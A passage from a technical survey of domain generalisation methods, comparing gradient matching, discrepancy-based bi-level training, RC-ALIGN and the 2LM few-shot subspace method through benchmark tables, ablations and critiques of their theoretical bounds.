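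The arithmetic method averaged 65.0% on the five DomainBed datasets, against 63.9% for Fish, 63.6% for MLDG and 63.3% for pooled training. It was the best of 15 methods on every dataset except DomainNet, where it scored 41.5% and Fish scored 42.7%.

### Adam in the inner loop

Some of this improvement comes from the optimiser. Adam, a common choice for training networks, bases each step on a running average made up of 90% of the previous average and 10% of the new gradient. If the inner steps cycle through three domains, each step soon contains about 37% of the current domain's gradient, 33% of the previous domain's and 30% of the one before. Each step is then almost the same as a step on all three domains pooled, which leaves little to match between them. Wang and colleagues therefore use plain gradient descent in the inner loop and Adam only for the outer update.

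Their ablation on PACS separates the two changes:

| Inner steps | Fish | Arithmetic method |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed batches, no running average | 85.3% | 85.9% |
| One domain per step, running average | 85.4% | 85.7% |
| One domain per step, no running average | 86.1% | 86.5% |

Removing the running average raised Fish by 0.7 points and the arithmetic method by 0.8, both more than the 0.4 points between them. The arithmetic method also led with mixed batches, where no step belongs to a particular domain, so better balance between domains cannot fully explain its lead. On OfficeHome, using Adam in the outer loop raised Fish from 66.8% to 69.0%, while the arithmetic method reached 69.4% with the same optimisers. Its published lead over Fish on that dataset was 0.8 points, so the optimiser accounts for about half of that lead.

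Shi and colleagues used Adam on five of their six WILDS tasks. Unless they reset Adam's running average between steps, those scores come from largely mixed gradients and provide little evidence about gradient matching.

### Perturbing the virtual step

Qin, Lee and Tu (2026), in *Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation at First-Order Cost for Domain Generalization*, published in October 2026, changed where first-order MLDG measures the held-out loss. They wanted the model to end in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. The established tool for this is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill before computing the gradient. Applying SAM at both ends of the virtual step takes four gradient evaluations. The cheaper version reuses the gradient from $A$ and needs only two, as many as first-order MLDG:

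$$w'=w-\alpha g_A+\rho\,\frac{g_A}{\|g_A\|}=w-\Big(\alpha-\frac{\rho}{\|g_A\|}\Big)g_A .$$

Qin and colleagues trained detectors of artificial speech on six types of attack, each with and without added noise, which gave 12 domains. They tested two networks on four other collections. The table shows the average equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common.

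| Training | Gradient evaluations | AASIST network | Conformer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, same noisy data | 1 | 9.9% | 9.6% |
| Pooled, with SAM | 2 | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| First-order MLDG | 2 | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| MLDG with SAM at both ends | 4 | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| MLDG with the cheaper perturbation | 2 | 8.3% | 8.4% |

The version that needs less computation cut MLDG's average error by 23.4% on one network and 7.6% on the other, and beat both MLDG and pooled training on the same data in all eight tests. But each result comes from a single random seed. With $\rho=0.005$ instead of 0.01, the AASIST network did slightly worse than it did with MLDG on two of the three collections tested, although it did well again at 0.001. This irregular pattern suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

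The formula also casts doubt on gradient matching as the explanation for the gain over MLDG. With the published settings, $\alpha=0.001$ and $\rho=0.01$, the factor in brackets is negative whenever the gradient is shorter than 10. The virtual step then raises the loss on $A$, and the inner-product term changes sign, so the method penalises aligned gradients. If the gradients were usually that short, the gain came from something else, such as flatter solutions. *DGS-MLDG*, an earlier method for speech from the same group, takes the opposite approach and removes conflicting parts of the gradients. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) argues for pursuing both aims, and uses random noise to find weights with aligned gradients without computing second derivatives.

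### Accuracy without nested derivatives

There is little evidence that dropping the nested derivative reduces accuracy. In the expansion, dropping it only weakens the reward for matching, which a larger step can restore, and Fish did as well as direct optimisation on the squares and ovals. The evidence still lacks a comparison of exact and first-order MLDG on a standard benchmark, using the same code and tuning the step size for each. Some newer nested methods have already dropped the derivative. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), for example, uses first-order gradients to save computation.

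The remaining benefit is modest. Wang and colleagues re-ran four methods on the five DomainBed datasets, with and without SWAD. SWAD averages the weights of many models from a single training run and needs no domain labels.

| Method | Without SWAD | With SWAD |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 63.6% | 65.9% |
| MLDG | 64.1% | 66.4% |
| Fish | 64.3% | 66.5% |
| Arithmetic method | 65.0% | 66.7% |

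SWAD improved pooled training by 2.3 points, more than any other method did, and cut the arithmetic method's lead over pooled training from 1.4 points to 0.8. Wang and colleagues classify MLDG as a first-order method, so their version probably left out the second derivatives too.

Independent results on text are less favourable. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) combined texts from two sources, such as clinical notes from different sites, and reversed the correlation between source and label at test time. Gradient matching should discourage reliance on this kind of misleading cue. Each method had 16 random settings and five final runs. Averaged over three datasets, worst-group accuracy was 56% for Fish and 57% for pooled training. Resampling the training data to remove the correlation raised it to 64–65%.

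## Aligning held-out domains with a discrepancy measure, 2022 to 2026

MLDG, MetaReg and most of their successors evaluate the fitted model by its classification loss on a held-out domain. In 2022, Jia and Zhang replaced this loss, in both the inner and the outer problem, with a discrepancy, a measure of how differently the same classifiers behave on two domains. Their method averaged 66.5% on the five DomainBed datasets, 3.2 points above pooled training. In their ablation, nearly all of that gain came from the nesting, which is unusual. But nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, and the accompanying theory guarantees very little. A related method from 2026 gained more from its alignment loss than from nesting.

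### Adversarial feature alignment

The method belongs to an older family that tries to give the features the same distribution in every source domain. *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization* (2021) lists the usual members. DANN trains an adversary, a second network, to identify an image's domain from its features, while the feature network learns to prevent this. CDANN aligns each class separately, and MMD combines an adversary with a different measure of the distance between distributions. CORAL, the most accurate of the methods compared earlier, needs no adversary.

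Aligning whole feature distributions can reduce accuracy when some classes are more common in one domain than in another. Suppose 10% of the photographs and 90% of the sketches show dogs, and the rest show horses. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them labels the same share of images "dog" in both, so its error rates on photographs and sketches add up to at least 80%.

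The problem is milder in PACS but still serious. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) measured how much class frequencies differ between the PACS domains. Matching the class frequencies of the photographs would require relabelling 11% of the art paintings and 37% of the sketches. With perfectly aligned features, the error rates on photographs and sketches would therefore add up to at least 37%. In DomainBed, pooled training misclassified 2.8% of photographs and 20.7% of sketches when each was the target, and these error rates add up to 23.5%.

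None of the three adversarial methods beat pooled training's average of 63.3% in DomainBed. DANN reached 62.6%, CDANN 62.0% and MMD 58.8%. Most of MMD's deficit comes from DomainNet, where it scored only 23.4%.

### The Y-discrepancy

Jia and Zhang use a measure that takes the labels into account. Let $f$ be the feature network, $G$ the set of available classifiers on its features, and $R_a$ the average loss in domain $a$. The Y-discrepancy between domains $a$ and $b$ is the largest gap in loss that any of these classifiers shows:

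$$\text{disc}_f(a,b)=\sup_{g\in G}\big|R_a(g\circ f)-R_b(g\circ f)\big| .$$

The fever example shows why this discrepancy detects both kinds of shift. In the version with a conditional shift, a fifth of the readings in each place lie between the ward's threshold of 37.5 °C and the village practice's threshold of 38 °C. The rule "above 38" is always right in the practice but wrong for 20% of patients on the ward, so the discrepancy is at least 0.2. DANN's adversary would detect no difference, because the readings have the same distribution in both places.

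For an example of covariate shift, suppose both places use a threshold of 38 °C, but 5% of readings in the practice and 40% on the ward fall between 38 and 39 °C. A rule with a threshold of 39 °C misses exactly these patients, so its error rates differ by 35 points and the discrepancy is at least 0.35. The correct rule still makes no errors in either place, so a high discrepancy does not prove that no classifier works well in both.

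The measure is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but it can be zero for two different domains if every available classifier has the same error rate on both. Differences in class frequency also set a lower bound on it, because the available classifiers include those that always predict the same class. If a classifier always predicts "dog", the gap between its error rates on two domains equals the difference in how common dogs are. In PACS, the frequency of at least one class differs by 12 percentage points between photographs and sketches, so no change to the features can bring the discrepancy between those two domains below 0.12.

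Zhang and colleagues had used the same quantity a year earlier, calling it a transfer measure, and saw the problem with taking the worst case over all classifiers. In one of their examples, a single feature runs from −1 to 1 and separates two classes perfectly at 0 in both domains, but the first class makes up 10% of one domain and 90% of the other. The largest gap in error between the domains is 0.8 over all thresholds, but only 0.04 over thresholds within 0.05 of the correct one. They argue that only classifiers close to the best one matter, since nobody would deploy the others.

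Their training method therefore searches for the worst classifier near the current one. It minimises the average source loss plus the difference between the highest and lowest source loss under that nearby classifier. This is a single-level min-max problem. Training is slow because finding the worst classifier took 20 or 30 gradient ascent steps for each model update. On two of the four datasets, they started from models already trained with other algorithms.

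Jia and Zhang also used the search to test existing methods. Starting from a model trained on PACS with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, they found a nearby classifier with about the same accuracy on a source domain but more than 30% lower accuracy on the target. CORAL's features were more robust to the search than those of most other methods. Target accuracy could therefore vary widely among classifiers with good source accuracy, a problem they hoped to reduce with a second level of optimisation.

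### The algorithm

In Jia and Zhang's bi-level problem, the outer variable $w$ is a starting point for the feature network. The inner problem runs a few gradient steps from there to reduce the discrepancies among the sources in the training part $A$, ending at $v^*(w)$. The outer problem adjusts the start to reduce the discrepancy between the held-out domain $b$ and those sources:

$$\min_w\sum_{a\in A}\text{disc}_{v^*(w)}(a,b),\qquad v^*(w)\approx\arg\min_v\sum_{a<a'\in A}\text{disc}_v(a,a').$$

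Searching all classifiers for the largest gap is infeasible, so each pair of source domains has its own adversarial classifier.

1. Choose one source domain at random as $b$. The others form $A$.
2. For each pair of domains in $A$, take a gradient step on the pair's adversarial classifier to widen the gap between its two losses.
3. Take a virtual step on the feature network to narrow these gaps, from $w$ to $w'$.
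4. With the features at $w'$, train the adversarial classifiers that compare $b$ with each domain in $A$, again to widen the gaps.
5. Compute the gradient that narrows the gaps from step 4 at $w'$, but apply it to $w$. Discard $w'$.
6. Take an ordinary step on the classification loss in $A$, for both the feature network and the classifier that will make the predictions.

Step 6 is essential because the feature network can narrow the gap between two losses either by lowering the higher one or by raising the lower one. Features that carry no information have a very small discrepancy.

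After these rounds, a final phase trains on all the source domains without holding one out. It starts from the learned initialisation and minimises the classification loss together with the discrepancies among the sources.

Each step of training takes little computation, because step 5 uses the first-order approximation, but there are many steps. PACS, with three sources, has one pair in the inner problem and two in the outer. DomainNet, with five sources, has six and four, which requires ten adversarial classifiers in total. If every domain takes a turn as $b$, the number of gradient computations grows with the cube of the number of sources.

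If the virtual step had length zero, the random choice of $b$ would cover every pair of sources in turn, and the rounds would amount to single-level discrepancy training. The nesting changes the point at which the feature network's gradient is computed. By the expansion in the previous section, this favours features for which narrowing the gaps among the sources also narrows the gap to the held-out domain. The default is five virtual steps with a learning rate of 0.00005. With plain gradient descent, these steps would together be half as long as MLDG's single step of 0.0005, which already looked too short to have much effect. But Jia and Zhang name Adam as their optimiser, which rescales the steps and could make them considerably longer.

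The adversary's gradient ascent may also miss the worst classifier, so the gap it finds is only a lower bound on the discrepancy, and a small gap can mean that the adversary is weak. The gap can instead grow indefinitely, because the usual classification loss has no upper limit and a classifier can keep widening the gap by becoming more confident in wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues restarted their adversary from the current classifier every time, which kept the two close. Jia and Zhang's adversaries continue from their state in the previous round, and the published algorithm sets no limit on them.

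### The bound and the convex hull

Jia and Zhang support the method with a bound on the expected error in a new domain, which relies on the convex hull of the source domains, the set of all their mixtures. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) introduced the argument, for a divergence that compares only inputs, that if no two sources differ by more than $\epsilon$, then no two mixtures do either. The same holds for the Y-discrepancy because a classifier's error on a mixture is the weighted average of its errors on the sources, and two averages of the same numbers cannot differ by more than the largest and smallest of those numbers do. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) still builds on this result.

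A mixture of photographs and cartoons is a pile that contains some of each. It does not contain pictures halfway between the two, so a set of sketches lies outside the hull, and the result says nothing about it directly. The bound therefore has a term for the distance from the target $T$ to the hull. With $N$ sources and $h$ for the whole model,

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T(h)]\le\mathbb{E}\big[\text{disc}(T,\text{hull})\big]+\frac1N\sum_iR_i(h)+\frac2N\sum_{i<j}\text{disc}(i,j).$$

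The expectation is over targets drawn at random from a distribution over domains. The first term on the right is unknown, and Jia and Zhang estimate it. With probability at least $1-5\delta$, they argue, it is at most approximately the sum of

- the average discrepancy between each held-out domain and the others, as measured in training,
- the discrepancies among the sources once more,
- $4\sqrt{\big(8d\log(2en/d)+8\log(4/\delta)\big)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of images per domain and $d$ the VC dimension of the classifiers, and
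- $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2N)}$.

With realistic values, the bound guarantees nothing because it exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate. For $N=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last term alone is 0.71, and the bound holds with a probability of only 75%. Raising that probability to 95% requires $\delta=0.01$, which increases the term to 0.88. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require 150 source domains, even with $\delta=0.05$. The third term is larger. A linear classifier for two classes on the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 has a VC dimension of 2,049, and a PACS domain has about 2,000 training images, which makes the term about 15. On DomainNet it is still about 4.

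The word "approximately" refers to a step in which the proof replaces the average of all sources with the average of all but the held-out one. For fixed features, this is harmless. With three sources, the held-out domain makes up a third of the full average, so its gap to that average is exactly two-thirds of its gap to the average of the other two, and the replacement never underestimates the gap. But the same step also changes the features. The bound concerns features adapted to all the sources, while the discrepancies are measured on features adapted without the held-out domain. The proof also treats the held-out domains as fresh draws, although the feature network has trained on each of them in other rounds, so their discrepancies are probably lower than those of a new domain.

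There is also a shorter route that needs no hull. Let $\bar S$ be the equal mixture of all sources. By the definition of the discrepancy,

$$R_T(h)\le\frac1N\sum_iR_i(h)+\text{disc}(T,\bar S).$$

This bound is at least as tight as the one Jia and Zhang derive from the same ingredients, and it does not contain the discrepancies among the sources. The theory therefore gives a reason for the outer objective, which imitates the gap between a new domain and the sources, but not for the inner one. Whether the inner objective helps has to be judged from the experiments.

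### Results and ablations

Jia and Zhang followed the DomainBed protocol with source validation. They also ran MetaReg, which the original DomainBed study had left out, under the same protocol. The table shows percentage accuracy on unseen domains.

| Dataset | Pooled training | MetaReg | Jia and Zhang | Gain over pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.2 | 86.8 | 1.3 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 76.7 | 80.7 | 3.2 |
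| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 67.6 | 69.8 | 3.3 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 48.2 | 51.0 | 4.9 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 43.4 | 44.2 | 3.3 |
| Average | 63.3 | 64.0 | 66.5 | 3.2 |

MLDG averaged 63.6% and CORAL 64.6%, so the new method was also well ahead of the best older method. It had the highest accuracy on all five datasets. Jia and Zhang averaged three repetitions but report no error margins. The DomainBed margins for pooled training were at most 0.4 points on VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, so gains of more than 3 points there are unlikely to be due to chance. The gain on TerraIncognita is less certain, because the margin for pooled training was 1.8 points.

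Most of the baseline scores are within 0.1 points of DomainBed's published scores, which suggests Jia and Zhang took them from there. Their own method then ran in different code, with several more settings to tune and far more gradient steps per trial. Pooled training can also be improved with less computation. In the runs by Wang and colleagues described earlier, averaging weights with SWAD raised its score to 65.9%.

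The ablation varied the objective at each level:

| Inner problem | Outer problem | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy, single level | None | 84.7 | 41.2 |
| Classification | Discrepancy | 85.5 | 41.7 |
| Discrepancy and classification | Classification | 85.9 | 40.8 |
| Discrepancy | Discrepancy | 86.8 | 44.2 |

Reducing the discrepancy in a single level did no better overall than pooled training, losing 0.8 points on PACS and gaining 0.3 on DomainNet. Nesting added 2.1 points on PACS and 3.0 on DomainNet. In the MASF ablation, by contrast, the new losses had contributed more than the virtual step. The bound justifies only the outer discrepancy, but using that alone (second row) brought no gain over pooled training on PACS and a gain of 0.8 points on DomainNet.

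This is the strongest published evidence for nesting in a method of this kind, but it is hard to explain. If the virtual steps are as short as the formulas imply, the two versions compute nearly the same gradients, so the 3-point gap on DomainNet, where results vary little between runs, needs another explanation. The cause could be the final phase, which gives the nested version additional training on the discrepancies, or tuning, since the nested version has more settings to search. A run that keeps all the steps but sets the virtual step to zero, like the control that Da Li and colleagues ran for MLDG, would separate these explanations.

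Jia and Zhang also tried their discrepancies in the frameworks of older methods. An MLDG-style version, which adds the inner objective, evaluated before the virtual step, to the outer objective, reached 86.1% on PACS and 42.8% on DomainNet, compared with 84.9% and 41.2% for the original MLDG. A MetaReg-style version, which penalises the distance from the starting point, reached 85.5% and 43.7%. All three forms of nesting did better than the single-level discrepancy on both datasets, so it is less likely that a lucky search explains the gain.

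Finally, they measured the discrepancies. Single-level and nested training both made the sources more alike than pooled training did, but nested training also had the lowest discrepancy between the sources and the held-out domain. Strictly, the method can only reduce the discrepancy between a source that stands in for the target and the other sources, though the survey by Khoee and colleagues describes it as reducing the discrepancy between the target and the sources.

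Jia and Zhang released their code, but no one else seems to have rerun the method. Later papers that include it in their tables, such as the one discussed next, copy its scores.

### Class frequencies and class appearance

In February 2026, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* proposed a successor called RC-ALIGN. In the title, "marginal" refers to how common each class is, and "conditional" to how the images in each class look. The covariate and conditional shifts used so far split the joint distribution the other way round.

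The split leads to a bound that handles unequal class frequencies much better than the Y-discrepancy. Let $\pi_b(c)$ be the share of class $c$ in the held-out domain, $\pi_A(c)$ its share in the mixture of the other sources, and $R_{A,c}$ the average loss on class $c$ in that mixture. Then

$$R_b\le R_A+\sum_c|\pi_b(c)-\pi_A(c)|\,R_{A,c}+L\sum_c\pi_b(c)\,W(P_{b,c},P_{A,c}).$$

The last sum uses a Wasserstein distance $W$ to compare each class's features in the sources and the held-out domain, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the features. Suppose dogs make up 10% of the sources and 90% of the held-out domain, horses make up the rest, and the model misclassifies 5% of dogs and 1% of horses. The middle term is then $0.8\times0.05+0.8\times0.01=0.048$. If dogs and horses look the same in both, the actual error rises from 1.4% to 4.6%, within the bound. The Y-discrepancy for this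 pair of domains would be at least 0.8. A change in class frequencies matters only to the extent that the model misclassifies the classes concerned, and ordinary training already reduces those mistakes.

For the last term, RC-ALIGN uses an alignment loss that pulls the features of each image towards the average features of its class in the other domains and away from those of other classes. The paper states that the Wasserstein term is at most the sum of this loss, the spread of the features within each class, and the diameter $R$ of the feature space. This bound holds trivially because no Wasserstein distance can exceed the diameter and the other two quantities are never negative. The proof contains a sharper version that subtracts $\log N$, where $N$ is now the number of class averages in the comparison. For PACS, $N$ is 20 and $\log N$ is about 3. If the features have length 1, $R$ is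 at most 2, so the constant $R - \log N$ is negative and the bound can be informative.

As empirical support, the paper reports a correlation of 0.69 on VLCS between the alignment loss on the target and the gap between target and source error. The measurements come from every tenth step of the same few training runs, so they are far from independent, and the reported significance is much too strong. Differences between the four targets could also explain some of the correlation.

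RC-ALIGN has an inner step on the classification and alignment losses together, with blended features from pairs of source domains. The outer loss is the classification loss on the held-out domain. That is close to the third row of Jia and Zhang's ablation, which had done poorly on DomainNet. With a different alignment loss it did better:

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
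|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 68.9 |
| MLDG | 84.9 | 77.2 | 66.8 | 47.7 | 69.2 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| Jia and Zhang | 86.8 | 80.7 | 69.8 | 51.0 | 72.1 |
| PCL | 88.7 | 78.0 | 71.6 | 52.1 | 72.6 |
| RC-ALIGN | 87.5 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 52.6 | 73.0 |

The lead over Jia and Zhang is 0.9 points, but the scores come from different groups and the comparison leaves out DomainNet. SWAD, which has no nested problem, is level with Jia and Zhang, and PCL, which uses a contrastive loss to group images of the same class, is ahead of them.

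In an ablation on VLCS, pooled training scored 77.5%. Adding the alignment loss without nesting raised this to 79.6%, nesting brought it to 80.2%, and the blended features to 81.0%. Accuracy on the hardest domain rose in the same order, from 64.3% to 66.9%, 67.4% and 68.5%. The alignment loss thus added 2.1 points and nesting 0.6. Alignment also contributed more than nesting in MASF, but less in Jia and Zhang's method. One likely reason is that the loss here works class by class, so it helped even without nesting, whereas the Y-discrepancy did not. Training on OfficeHome took 1.45 times as long as pooled training.

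The paper also reports the best average on five datasets where some classes have many images and others have few, in proportions that differ between domains. Pooled training reaches 95.8% on the sketches in the PACS version, compared with 79.3% when sketches are an unseen target. The models in this test were therefore probably trained on all the domains, so the results concern rare classes more than unseen domains.

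### Stability theory for bi-level minimax training

The inner problem in Jia and Zhang's method is a minimax problem, in which the adversarial classifiers widen the gaps and the feature network narrows them. *On the Stability and Generalization of First-order Bilevel Minimax Optimization* (Zhang and Yuan, 2026) gave the first general analysis of how well solutions to bi-level problems of this kind generalise. The analysis applies only partly to Jia and Zhang's method, because it assumes that the outer problem is a plain minimisation on validation data, whereas their outer problem also includes adversaries.

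The argument uses stability. If the trained parameters depend little on any single validation example, training cannot have overfitted the validation set by much. Specifically, if replacing one of the $m$ validation examples and retraining moves the final parameters by $\beta$ on average, and the outer loss changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance, then the expected gap between the loss on the validation data and on new data is at most $\ell\beta$.

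Zhang and Yuan bound the gap after $T$ outer steps by a constant times $T/m$ when all variables take one step at a time and the step sizes shrink fast enough. With larger steps, the bound grows as a higher power of $T$. For convex outer problems, stopping after about $\sqrt m$ steps gives a total excess error of order $1/\sqrt m$. More validation data therefore helps, and so does taking fewer steps, as long as the model still learns enough.

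With $K$ inner steps for every outer one, as in Jia and Zhang's method, the bound becomes

$$O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt3^{\,T}\,T^{c+1}K^{(c+1)T+1}}{m}\right)$$

for a constant $c$ between 0 and 1 that depends on the step sizes. It grows exponentially with the number of outer steps. In their own experiment, which trained an image generator on frames of Charlie Chaplin, Zhang and Yuan used $T=50$, $K=300$ and $m=2{,}000$. The expression then exceeds $10^{130}$, so it cannot explain the modest gaps they observed. Their measurements do agree with its direction: too many steps at either level widened the gap, and slightly larger validation sets narrowed it.

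For domain generalisation, the main limitation is that the theory only compares the validation examples with further examples from the same distribution. If the held-out domain consists of sketches, the theory covers more sketches of the same kind, but not clip art. Treating each domain as a single example would make $m$ equal to 3 on PACS, and even the favourable bound of $T/m$ would then be useless after a few steps.

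*On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) gives a more usable result for a simpler case without adversaries. Both levels are regressions with squared error, so the nested gradient depends on two functions that must be learned from data: the inner solution and the average outer label for each input. The bound adds the errors of these two functions, so extra data at one level stops helping once the error from the other level dominates. El Khoury and colleagues recommend balancing the two sample sizes.

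Leaving out one domain at a time is unbalanced in this sense because, on DomainNet, four sources go into the inner problem and one into the outer. But the result assumes both levels draw their inputs from the same distribution, and methods for unseen domains hold out a domain to break that assumption.

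## Domain subspaces for few-shot learning, 2023

In few-shot domain generalisation, a model must use a few labelled examples from the target domain to tell apart classes that were absent from its training. In *Bi-level Meta-learning for Few-shot Domain Generalization*, Qin, Song and Jiang (2023) proposed 2LM, a nested method that learns a separate feature subspace for each source domain. On unseen domains, 2LM was about 7 points more accurate than a network trained jointly on all the sources, but no better than a rival method without a nested problem. Both levels minimise the same objective, so in theory the nesting is equivalent to training all the variables together.

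### New classes from a new domain

A few-shot task has a support set of a few labelled images per class and a query set of images to classify. For example, a botanist might label five photographs of each of ten orchid species and ask the model to identify the species in the remaining photographs. In their MAML experiments, Finn and colleagues took the new classes from the same image collection as the training classes, but here they can come from a very different one. As in MAML, the model can use the target's support labels to solve an inner problem at test time.

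The standard benchmark, Meta-Dataset, combines 13 image collections. Researchers train models on some of the classes in eight of them: ImageNet, Omniglot (handwritten characters from 50 alphabets), aircraft, birds, textures, quick drawings, fungi and flowers. They then test the models on other classes from these eight seen domains and on five unseen domains: traffic signs, MSCOCO's everyday scenes, MNIST digits, and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They draw 600 random tasks from each collection, with varying numbers of classes and up to 100 labelled images per class.

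Some of the unseen domains are more similar to the training domains than others. In the supplement to the 2LM paper, Xiaorong Qin and colleagues report that a network trained only on Omniglot reached 92.8% on MNIST, compared with 78.0% for one trained on ImageNet. On the other four unseen domains, the ImageNet network did best of the eight networks trained on a single domain.

Joint training, the equivalent of pooled training here, fits one feature network to all eight sources, with a separate final classifier for each. On eight of the 13 collections, it was less accurate than the best single-domain network, although it had far more data. Xiaorong Qin and colleagues attribute this to different features being useful in different domains.

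### A subspace for each domain

The feature network in 2LM, a ResNet-18, turns each image into a vector $z$ of 512 numbers. For each source domain $k$, the method learns a $512\times384$ matrix $B_k$ whose columns span a subspace, and it projects the features onto this subspace by multiplying them by

$$\Pi_k=B_k\,(B_k^{\top}B_k)^{-1}B_k^{\top}.$$

With two features and $B=(1,1)^{\top}$, every entry of $\Pi$ is $\tfrac12$, so the vector $(3,1)$ becomes $(2,2)$. The projection keeps the average of the two features and discards their difference. Similarly, the subspace for handwritten characters could discard colour while the subspace for birds keeps it.

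Many matrices span the same subspace; doubling $B_k$, for instance, leaves $\Pi_k$ unchanged. 2LM therefore compares subspaces through their projections, using the squared distance $\|\Pi_j-\Pi_k\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared differences between their entries. For two lines at an angle $\varphi$, this equals $2\sin^2\varphi$, which is 0 if they coincide and 2 if they are perpendicular.

The inner problem fits a subspace and a linear classifier $c_k$ for each domain. The outer problem learns the weights $\theta$ of the feature network and a prior subspace, with matrix $B_0$, which keeps the domain subspaces close together:

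$$\min_{\theta,\,B_0}\;\sum_{k}\;\min_{B_k,\,c_k}\Big\{L_k(\theta,B_k,c_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\Pi_k-\Pi_0\|_F^2\Big\}.$$

The penalty is weak. Two 384-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional space share at least 256 dimensions, so their squared distance is at most 256. With the published setting of $\lambda=0.001$, the penalty cannot exceed 0.128. Raising the probability of the right class from 80% to 91% lowers an image's classification loss by about the same amount.

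Each of the 240,000 training iterations has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of images from every source domain.
2. Start from the $B_k$ and $c_k$ of the previous iteration and take two gradient steps on each inner problem.
3. Update $\theta$ and $B_0$ using the gradient of the same losses on the same batches, with the new $B_k$ and $c_k$ held constant.

2LM never holds out a domain, so its training does not simulate a change of domain.

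For a task from an unseen domain, 2LM freezes the feature network and fits a new subspace to the support set, again with a penalty for moving away from the prior. It then averages the projected features of each class's support images and assigns each query image to the class with the most similar average. For a task from a seen domain, it uses the stored subspace, which requires knowing which domain the task comes from.

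### The gradient when both levels share an objective

Let $w$ stand for the outer variables $\theta$ and $B_0$, and $v$ for all the $B_k$ and $c_k$. Both levels minimise the same function $G$, and $\nabla_vG=0$ at the inner minimum, so the indirect term of the nested gradient disappears, as it does in ADA:

$$\frac{dG}{dw}=\nabla_wG(w,v^*).$$

The feature network therefore needs only the ordinary gradient of the classification loss, and the prior needs only the gradient of the penalty, which pulls the prior towards the domain subspaces.

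Xiaorong Qin and colleagues prove this by assuming that the inner minimum is unique. It cannot be unique, because $B_k$ and $2B_k$ give the same projection, but the result still holds because such equivalent solutions have the same loss and the same gradient with respect to $w$.

Because both levels of 2LM share the objective $G$, minimising it over $v$ and then over $w$ gives the same minimum as minimising it over both together. 2LM's problem is therefore equivalent to ordinary joint training of a network with one projection per domain and a penalty on the distances to a common subspace. In MLDG or BiSDG, the outer loss differs from the inner one, so the nested problem has a different solution.

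After only two inner steps, $\nabla_vG$ is not exactly zero. A small example shows the effect. Let $w$ be the prior and $v$ the solution for one domain whose data favour $v=2$, with

$$G(w,v)=\tfrac12(v-2)^2+\tfrac12(v-w)^2 .$$

At $w=0$ the inner minimum is $v=1$, and the exact outer gradient is $-1$. The inner steps start from $v=0$ and have size 0.25.

| Inner steps | $v$ | Gradient with $v$ held constant | Gradient through the steps |
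|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.94 |
| Exact solution | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Holding $v$ constant gives errors of 0.5 and 0.25. Differentiating through the steps gives errors of 0.25 and 0.06, the squares of the first two. Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020), in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, proved a similar relationship for gradient descent on well-behaved inner problems. The error with $v$ held constant is at most proportional to the distance from the inner minimum, and the error from differentiating through the steps is close to the square of that error.

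2LM holds $v$ constant, which results in the larger error. Starting from the previous iteration's solution helps, because the inner minimum moves little if the outer variables change slowly. Even a poor inner solution does no serious harm, since the outer update is still a correct gradient step on $G$ for the current $v$.

In the experiments, solving the inner problem more accurately did not help beyond two steps. Accuracy on unseen domains was 68.8% with one inner step, 69.4% with two, 67.7% with three and 66.4% with five. One likely reason is that each inner problem uses a single batch, so further steps fit the subspace and classifier too closely to that batch. Training with one inner step, which is close to updating all the variables at once, was only 0.6 points less accurate than training with two.

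### What the subspaces and the prior add

The main ablation adds the two parts of 2LM in turn:

| Training | Seen domains | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 77.1% | 62.5% |
| With domain subspaces | 78.4% | 67.1% |
| With domain subspaces and a prior | 79.7% | 69.4% |

On unseen domains, the subspaces added 4.6 points and the prior added 2.2. Xiaorong Qin and colleagues also tested the full model with the penalty removed at test time. Its average over all 13 collections was 74.85%, which implies about 67.1% on the unseen ones, the same as without any prior. The prior therefore helped on unseen domains by limiting the fit to the support set rather than by improving the features. The matrix for a new subspace has almost 200,000 entries, and a support set may contain only a few images, so when several subspaces fit about equally well, even a weak penalty can determine which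 one is chosen.

The paper explains the gain from the subspaces differently. The gradient from domain $k$ passes through $\Pi_k$ before it reaches the feature network, so each domain acts only on features within its own subspace, which should reduce interference between domains. To test this, the researchers compared unprojected features and found an average accuracy of 72.6% for 2LM and 71.4% for joint training. Better features would then explain 1.2 points of the 4.3-point gain, and fitting or choosing a subspace for each task would explain the rest. But this division is uncertain, because the paper reports exactly the same accuracy for joint training in this comparison and in the ablation, although it describes different classifiers for the two.

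The size of the subspace matters much more than the number of inner steps. Accuracy on unseen domains was 53.3% with 256 dimensions, 63.5% with 320, 69.4% with 384 and 69.0% with 446. With all 512 dimensions, the projection would change nothing and 2LM would reduce to joint training.

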